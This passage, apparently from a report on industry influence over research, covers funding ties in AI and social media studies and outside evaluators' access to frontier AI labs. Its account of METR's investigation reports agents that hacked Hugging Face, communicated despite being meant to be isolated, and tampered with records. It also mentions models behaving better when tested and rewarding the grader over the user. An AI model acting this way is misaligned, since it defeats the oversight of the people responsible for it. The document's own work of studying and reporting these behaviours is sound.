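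Journals have no legal power, but companies want to publish in the best ones because doctors read them and sales staff can hand out the articles. A single journal that insisted on trial registration would probably have lost papers to its rivals. In 2004 the leading editors announced the rule together and set one deadline, so a company that refused to register its trials would have had to publish in a journal that fewer doctors read. The editors have not used the same threat to make companies release their trial data.

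## Whether company ties have shaped AI and social media research

Oostrom could measure the effect of company money on drug trials because different funders had paid for trials of the same pairs of drugs. Two recent studies of computing instead measured how many researchers have ties to technology companies and what those researchers work on.

Company ties can be common without doing any harm. They can also steer academics towards certain topics while every published result remains correct, or they can change the results themselves. There is good evidence that ties are common, and some evidence that academics with ties study different topics from those without. The evidence on whether ties change results comes mostly from individual cases, most of which involve Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

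### Company funding at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify each paper's funders. Companies funded under 2% of papers around 2015, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Governments and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022, roughly five times as many as companies did.

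The true share of papers with company support is probably higher. Some authors forget to name a funder, and the count leaves out help such as free computing power, data or access to a model. Google employees also have no reason to list a grant from Google in their papers.

The figures also stop in 2022, because the database had no later papers for some of the conferences, so they cover almost nothing after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Among the papers that named a funder, about 16% had company money, whereas Hao and colleagues found 29.3% among more recent papers on large AI models. Companies have also stopped sending some of their most important work to conferences. Meta released the paper on its first Llama model only as a preprint, and OpenAI published its GPT-4 report itself. The fall from 11% to 9% may be an early sign of this change, so it does not show that companies were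 losing influence.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages exaggerate the difference because each is a group's h-index divided by the number of papers in the group. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers in the group have at least h citations each.

| Funder named in the paper | Papers, 2018–22 | h-index | h-index divided by papers | Median citations |
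|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Government or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while one with government money needed 893. The method also favours small groups. If a group doubled in size and the new papers had the same spread of citations as the old ones, its h-index would rise but not double, so its percentage of highly cited papers would fall. The median is a fairer measure, and it still shows company-funded papers getting about twice as many citations as those with public or charitable money.

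There are innocent explanations for the gap. Companies can choose strong researchers to fund, and some company papers introduce widely used tools. Many people cite Meta's paper on PyTorch, a popular software library for machine learning, simply because they used it to build something. The type of funding is also a weak predictor of how many citations a particular paper will get. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between the two, which means funding type accounts for about 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they state.

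### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined a smaller set of papers in more detail, 295 on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for jobs at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, grants from these companies, and papers written with their employees. The journals require authors to report such ties from the past three to five years, depending on the journal.

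At least one author had a disclosable tie in 49% of the papers, and fewer than half of those papers mentioned it. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one author with such a tie.

This definition is broad. The most common tie was a past collaboration, so a psychologist who wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher four years ago could count as having a tie when studying Twitter. Many academics would not consider that a conflict of interest, which may be why they didn't report it. A paper with many authors is also more likely to include somebody with a tie, and only 21% of the individual authors had one. But public records are very incomplete. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked academic editors' CVs, they found that the public sources had shown only 14% of the years in which those editors had company funding.

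Company support is also very concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to a company. It is unclear from the data whether companies helped these authors become prominent or approached them when they already were.

Academic editors with recent company ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed those ties. About 11% of the papers these editors handled were by their own current or recent co-authors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no editor without company ties who had handled such a paper.

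Their most striking estimate is that about 80% of the papers had somebody with a company tie among the authors, editors or reviewers. They reached it as follows:

1. They knew of ties among the authors or editors of 194 of the 295 papers.
2. For the other 101, they did not know who most of the reviewers were. But 82 reviewers of 49 papers in the set had agreed to be named, and about 30% of these had a recent tie.
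3. They assumed that each remaining paper had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the named ones. The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is then about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance that at least one does.
4. Adding 51% of the 101 papers to the 194 gives about 83% of the total. Their published estimate is slightly lower, at 80%, with a range of 74% to 85%.

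The weakest assumption is that the 82 people who were willing to reveal their names resemble the many who weren't. The 80% estimate is also the share of papers that involved somebody with a tie, which is likely to be much higher than the share that a company influenced. A paper counts toward the 80% if one of its two reviewers had a grant from Google three years earlier, even if that reviewer wanted the journal to reject it.

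The study discloses a few company ties among its own researchers. Google and Meta each paid for accommodation at a conference that one or two of them attended, and one was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant but received none of the money. This does not undermine the study, but it shows how hard such ties are to avoid in this field.

### What people with ties study

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers into five groups by the earlier work they cited. In three of the groups (mental health, political behaviour and social networks), company ties were about as common as in the whole set. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and much less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. The misinformation papers often reported experiments on whether people would share false headlines.

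One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames their users. In an earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it with Coca-Cola's support for research linking obesity to a lack of exercise. Such research can be sound and still draw attention away from the product. They also note that Google, Facebook and Twitter have funded or helped with research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing a doubtful post.

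Research could have come to focus on users rather than algorithms without any company trying to distract anybody. After the 2016 American election, governments and newspapers demanded that Facebook act against false news, so it had a good reason to fund research on what might work. Researchers also need a company's help to study its algorithms, while anybody can show volunteers some headlines and ask which they would share. For most of the past decade, the platforms gave outsiders some data on what users did but hardly any on how the algorithms determined what users saw. These limits on access would have pushed academics towards studying users even if no company had ever given a grant.

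The differences in AI research look smaller. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of citations in company-funded papers go to ten fields, mostly within computer science, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for those with none. Company-funded papers cite linguistics somewhat more, and other papers cite more theory. However, these categories are so broad that studies of how to make a chatbot more helpful and how it misleads its users could both fall under language processing. A company could therefore strongly influence topics without changing these numbers much.

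### Whether ties change the findings

Neither study tested whether people with company ties reach different conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that researchers still need to look for such bias, particularly among papers on the same topic.

Oostrom's method would be difficult to apply to social media because an experiment on Facebook's feed usually needs Meta's help, so there are few independent experiments to compare. It should be easier to apply to AI, because Google, Anthropic and a university can all run the same test on a publicly available model. A researcher could collect published comparisons of Gemini with Claude and check whether each model does better when its own developer runs the test. The developers would also need to disclose their unpublished comparisons, since selective publication was probably the main problem in drug trials.

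For now, the best evidence on whether company ties have shaped findings is a set of cases that Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected in their earlier paper. One case involves different standards of proof. Researchers at Meta who measured whether Facebook improves people's well-being accepted results that chance would produce up to 10% of the time, twice the usual limit. A collaboration between Meta and outside academics, which looked at possible harms to democracy, was stricter. It found that people who stopped using Facebook before the 2020 election voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. Chance would produce a difference that large only 1.5% of the time, but the figure rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The collaboration therefore did not treat the result as significant, although it would have met the Meta researchers' 10% limit.

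This comparison is a fair criticism of Meta's research on well-being but a poor argument against the election research. The collaboration tested many outcomes, so it was right to apply the correction. The academics also had the final say over the analysis plan.

In another case, Meta employees reported that hate speech on Facebook fell after the company banned a number of important accounts. But hate speech had surged on every platform during the protests of 2020 and then subsided, so it might have fallen without the bans. Meta has presumably tried other measures, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find no published study of one that had failed. They suspect selective publication, which would be the same problem Turner found in antidepressant trials. Turner could read the unpublished trials in the FDA's files, but nobody has such files for Facebook.

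Four Meta employees have also given the US Congress documents that they say show the company hiding research on risks to children who use its virtual-reality headsets. They allege that Meta deleted evidence and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta says any such deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

Meta also cites privacy as its reason for withholding data from outsiders. It has an agreement with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, to give four academic laboratories data on teenagers who use its platforms. The agreement does not allow the laboratories to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Without data on posts, the academics will not be able to check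 whether such posts do harm. Privacy is a serious concern with teenagers, but secure data centres already let researchers use medical records that are at least as sensitive.

### Half the users were missing

In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) promised to give academics data on the links people shared and clicked on. A new body called Social Science One would organise access. Researchers waited almost two years for the data.

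Researchers had been using Facebook's data for about two years when, in September 2021, the company announced a serious error in it. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that the data covered only about half of Facebook's American users. Facebook had left out everyone with no detectable political leaning, according to the addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, an article that used the data and appeared weeks before the announcement. People with little interest in politics probably see different news from everyone else, so the error could have distorted any estimate of how much misinformation the average American saw.

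There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the error by comparing the data with figures that Facebook had recently published for another reason. Without those figures, the error might have lasted much longer. A company with a stake in the findings has less reason to look for such mistakes than the researchers who depend on the data, but only the company can see the complete records.

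### The 2020 election study

In early 2020, researchers at Meta proposed a much closer collaboration with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. The resulting project is probably the best-documented case of academics working inside a technology company's systems.

The founders of Social Science One recommended professors Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to Meta. Reissman reports in *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram Impact Democratic Processes* that Stroud and Tucker then approached other members of Social Science One, nearly all of whom agreed to join. Meta did not choose the other 15 academics, but it had worked with the group they came from.

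The academics on the project took no pay from Meta, which covered the research costs, but some had received money from the company before. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, six of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker, report research grants from Meta, and Stroud also reports paid consulting. The paper's disclosures even include trips to events where Meta paid for the authors' food, and are far more open than those of most people in the field.

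The academics proposed the questions and the experiments. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had final control over the text. They also registered their plans in advance. These terms are much better than the ones Betty Dong signed.

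The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, some volunteers saw posts newest first instead of in the order set by Facebook's algorithm. They spent less time on the site and saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes had not changed noticeably after three months. Two other experiments removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, and neither noticeably changed political attitudes. The fourth paper, which was less flattering to Facebook, found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news, and that 97% of the widely shared political links that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false reached more conservatives than liberals.

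### Independence by permission

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed people on both sides. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he called it "independence by permission", and Times Higher Education quotes his conclusion that this "is not independent at all". He explained why to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

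- Meta kept the raw data. The academics could have seen it by becoming temporary employees, but they refused because they wanted to stay independent. They checked Meta's code and watched its staff run analyses on a shared screen.
- Meta allowed only certain kinds of experiment. Some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization and test them, but the company refused.
- The academics did not always know what to ask for. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding.
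- Meta influenced which papers came first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had good reasons to agree.

The order mattered because the first papers got most of the attention. On the day they came out, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in a statement, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), that they added to evidence that Meta's platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did, and that the statement went further than the papers. Stroud and Tucker had stopped Meta from releasing the statement earlier.

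*Science* also objected to Clegg's statement, but journals benefit from dramatic stories too, and it had put the papers on its cover under the words "Wired to Split". *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), a commentary on the papers, argues that the evidence supported neither the cover nor Meta's claim that the research had cleared the company.

### The emergency measures

The experiment on Facebook's feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to calm the platform, including some that made news from unreliable sources less visible. The paper on the experiment did not mention them. The changes mattered because the comparison group was the volunteers who kept Facebook's usual algorithm, and Meta had altered their feed for part of the experiment.

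Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a different set of data from Meta and found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the emergency measures began. The original paper had reported that the algorithm showed people 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did. If the measures caused the entire drop and lasted for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less. The measures covered only part of the experiment, so the real correction is probably smaller. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

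It is less clear how the measures affected the main finding, that changing the feed did not change people's attitudes. Facebook's ordinary algorithm may be more inflammatory than the one in the experiment, so replacing it might have had a larger effect, but these data can't show whether it would have.

In their earlier paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret and compare them to putting filters on a factory's chimneys only while somebody is measuring the pollution. Both points are a little unfair. The *New York Times* and a congressional committee had reported on some of the changes, though the public still doesn't know when most of them began or what each one did. Meta also had an obvious reason to act that was unrelated to the study, since many people were falsely claiming that the election had been stolen.

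Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media*. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said no correction was needed but readers should know about the problem, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The original paper did warn that a different algorithm might give different results.

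The academics later wrote about the measures in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which traced how posts spread during the election. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary, exposure to misinformation generally dropped when Facebook was moderating most intensively. David Lazer told Northeastern University that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects". The paper's publication is good evidence that Meta could not silence the academics. The results also suggest that Facebook can reduce misinformation when it wants to, which is somewhat inconvenient for the company. But the paper came out 17 months after the first four, when far fewer people were paying attention.

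The collaboration seems to have produced honest papers that Meta influenced indirectly. The company decided which experiments were possible and changed the platform while one of them was running. A contract like this one, which protects the right to publish, does not prevent either. Outsiders might find it even harder to notice an AI developer changing its model during a study.

### Less access than before

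Meta did not repeat the project for the 2024 election. Senator Ed Markey wrote to the company to complain about this and about its decision that August to end access to CrowdTangle, a tool that had let researchers and journalists follow how public posts spread. Meta offers a replacement, the Content Library, which also covers public posts.

In the mid-2010s, most platforms let academics download large amounts of data through an API. They began to restrict this after 2018, when it emerged that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users, so privacy was a real concern. X, then called Twitter, went further after Elon Musk bought it. The company ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

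Researchers can still collect public posts with automated tools, but they risk being sued. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used such data to report that hate speech had increased under Musk. A judge dismissed the case in 2024. An academic without a legal department might still choose a safer topic, and that choice would not show up in a survey of grants or co-authors.

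Bagchi and colleagues could check the election study because Meta had shared the link data first promised through Social Science One. They had a data agreement with Meta, but the company did not fund or review their work. When they published, Meta had not updated those data since 2022, so nobody could use them to run the same check on the 2024 election.

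## Who decides which outsiders can examine frontier models

Researchers can criticise ChatGPT more easily than Facebook's feed. Only Meta can see what all its users see, but anyone can open an account with OpenAI, ask the model a thousand questions and publish the answers. OpenAI has no right to see the paper first. Asking questions is enough to show many of a model's faults, such as inventing legal cases or giving dangerous medical advice.

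Research becomes harder when outsiders want to know why a model does these things, or what it did inside the company before its release. Only the developer has the relevant records. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let external evaluators (outside people or organizations that test or investigate a company's models) work inside their offices. The companies choose the evaluators, decide what they can look at and can remove passages from what the evaluators publish. The evaluators named so far include non-profits and a few businesses, but no university.

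### What each level of access lets a researcher check

| Access | What a researcher can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published output, such as a paper or a proof | Whether the published work is correct | Anything the company left out |
| Paid use of the finished model | How it behaves, including errors, bias and dangerous advice | Why it behaves that way, and how earlier versions behaved |
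| The model's raw reasoning | Whether it planned something its answer does not mention | Reasoning it never wrote down |
| The weights | How the model works internally, and how it changes with further training | What it was trained on |
| Training records and earlier versions | When a behaviour appeared, and what rewarded it | How staff use the model and respond to warnings |
| Presence inside the company | Whether monitoring and safety rules work in practice | Whatever the company withholds |

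These levels don't always come in this order. For instance, anyone can download Llama's weights without learning much about its training data. Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it generates before it answers.

Until recently, external evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this misses harm a model can do while only the company is using it, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

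Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models work against their developers, stands to gain from this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the argument is sound, because a test just before release could not have prevented something the model had done months earlier.

Alexander Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, told TechCrunch that a company should, for example, be able to say whether its model ever tried to undermine the training meant to make it behave well (retold in Ukrainian by Сизов, 2026, in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*). For now, the public has to trust the company to look carefully and report its findings truthfully. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said evaluators could find out when a worrying behaviour began by comparing versions of the model saved during training.

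### Free ChatGPT for academics

The largest access programme for academics gives them only the use of the finished model that paying customers get, free of charge. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised free accounts to 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), participants would get a year of roughly what OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription provides.

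Within two weeks, more than 13,000 researchers had applied for a total of up to 65,000 accounts. OpenAI said it would hold a lottery among the eligible applicants for the first 10,000 accounts and put new applicants on a waiting list. In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the total to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, first come, first served. Each of these smaller grants covers the researcher and up to two collaborators for up to 12 months on the more basic Plus subscription.

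OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants to be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution and to have published in an eligible field in the past three years. The eligible fields are biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. A computer scientist who studies how models deceive people can therefore apply. Psychology and the social sciences aren't on the list, so the programme excludes many of the researchers who might study how chatbots affect their users.

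If OpenAI really draws names at random, it can't favour the projects it likes, which is an advantage over a telescope's time allocation committee. The same is true of first come, first served. But OpenAI still decides who is eligible, and it says that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

The programme, like the European Commission's RAISE scheme, mainly helps people who use AI to study something else. OpenAI says it does not want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention, but a researcher who wants to examine ChatGPT itself gets little that a subscription wouldn't provide. Axios points out that the programme does not offer the model weights or training data that many AI researchers say they need.

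OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping their models' weights private helps prevent misuse. This is a good reason not to publish them, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It is a weaker reason for denying all academics access, because researchers could study the weights on the companies' own machines. OpenAI has already agreed to let Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, do something similar.

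The terms also let OpenAI study how academics use ChatGPT, combine those records with public data and publish the results in aggregate. By default, OpenAI does not train models on what academics enter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's economists examined how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT over the summer. Participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. They may be right, but OpenAI was studying its own product and relied partly on the opinions of people who were getting it free. Independent academics could check the study only if OpenAI shared the records.

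### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models were working as agents that could carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to help investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the investigators could and could not do.

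Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, first worked at OpenAI's offices for two days. They then sent OpenAI a private report with questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they said in a second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger set and another two days. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, none of which an academic with a paid account could have seen.

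OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover. It set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July onwards. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later period.) METR could not look into earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or how OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not confirm its claims. It could therefore describe the agents' actions in detail, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

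The data also included over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Researchers can partly guard against this by giving the same work to models from different developers, planting known problems to see whether the models find them, and checking a sample by hand, but all of this takes time and money. The data was also missing some relevant activity, and the agents being studied had tampered with some of the records, making it look as if they had run different commands. METR found this tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

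OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report had contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to print 30 of them, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, apart from what the report points out. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

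METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It was more worried about another influence on its report. While drafting and editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It admits that this affected some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

The report was still embarrassing for OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. So outsiders could publish an adverse finding, provided it concerned the agents' behaviour during the agreed dates. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted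 investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That agency does not need an airline's permission to investigate, and the airline does not edit its findings.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

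On 18 September more than 100 people published a letter saying what such promises should include. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, many other academics and people who work for evaluators. Joy Buolamwini, who tested face-recognition systems from outside in 2018, also signed. They addressed all frontier AI companies and set five conditions:

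- **Independence.** Evaluators should control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings.
- **Variety.** Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. Companies could remove material only for a limited time, and only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
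- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators should not risk a lawsuit or lose their funding because they reached an unflattering conclusion.
- **Full access.** They should see what senior staff doing similar safety work can see, apart from customers' sensitive data, and be able to talk to relevant staff one to one.

The first and fourth conditions address what happened to Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri in drug research. But the letter lets the companies choose the evaluators. Its signatories also say that embedded evaluators cannot replace wider access for independent researchers, so it would be unfair to read the letter as proposing that a few favoured organisations do all the evaluation.

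### How Anthropic answered

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and desks. Until then, METR had mostly reviewed Anthropic's documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes one such review, for which METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report. This material let METR judge Anthropic's reasoning, but METR still relied on the company to describe its own work.

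Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on independence.

In November, the new arrangement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up other developers.

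This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how Anthropic makes research faster would be useful to its rivals, and spreading it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge for themselves evidence they haven't seen. METR did negotiate the right to say that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know what they are taking on trust, which they could not have known from most of the drug trials whose sponsors analysed the data.

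According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without people, and led some in the field to call for new rules.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR could not restrain the company. METR has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading. But the November report suggests that an evaluator with no power over a company can still give the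 public new information.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. The table combines their own announcements with details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
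| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

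These projects go well beyond testing a finished model. METR will be able to sample versions saved during training, which would help it work out when a behaviour changed. Still, the access falls short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

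Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. If it finds that this model deceives its users, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete report, but it cannot tell the public. This may be the most important restriction in the agreement, because evaluators wanted to be inside the company largely to see what models do before release.

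The rules on talking to staff are also strict. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

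Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

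Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but thinks it has broken Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can meet such a general pledge while controlling nearly all the details. Since 2024, American and British government institutes have also tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements.

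Supporters of cooperation can fairly point out that OpenAI has invited its critics back. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work showing that models can increasingly put what the grader rewards above what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. Neither that finding nor METR's August report flattered OpenAI, and both organisations now have more access than before. But they are only two organisations, and it would be hard to identify an evaluator that OpenAI had quietly decided not to invite again. METR also admits that it thinks about future access when it writes.

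### A proof that outsiders could check

Outsiders need none of these arrangements when everything that matters is in the published text. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, written by AI and checked by computer, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

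The committee could confirm OpenAI's result and criticise its conduct in the same document. It could work from published text, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on which model produced it or how the company trained that model. If OpenAI had withdrawn all cooperation halfway through, other mathematicians could still have checked the argument line by line.

Claims about safety can rarely be checked this way. If OpenAI says that a model never tried to undermine its own training, the evidence is in millions of unpublished records, and outside experts cannot confirm the claim from the announcement alone. Even the text of the proof leaves some questions open, such as how much the model had learned from the earlier work during training. Academics are therefore much better placed to check what AI has achieved in mathematics than what it does inside the company.

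### What the law entitles researchers to

Europe has gone furthest in giving researchers legal rights to data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study serious risks to the public, such as harm to children. The regulator decides who qualifies. A platform can ask it to change a request in order to protect trade secrets or security, but cannot choose the researchers. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine, and they mainly concern data, so they don't entitle anybody to a model's weights.

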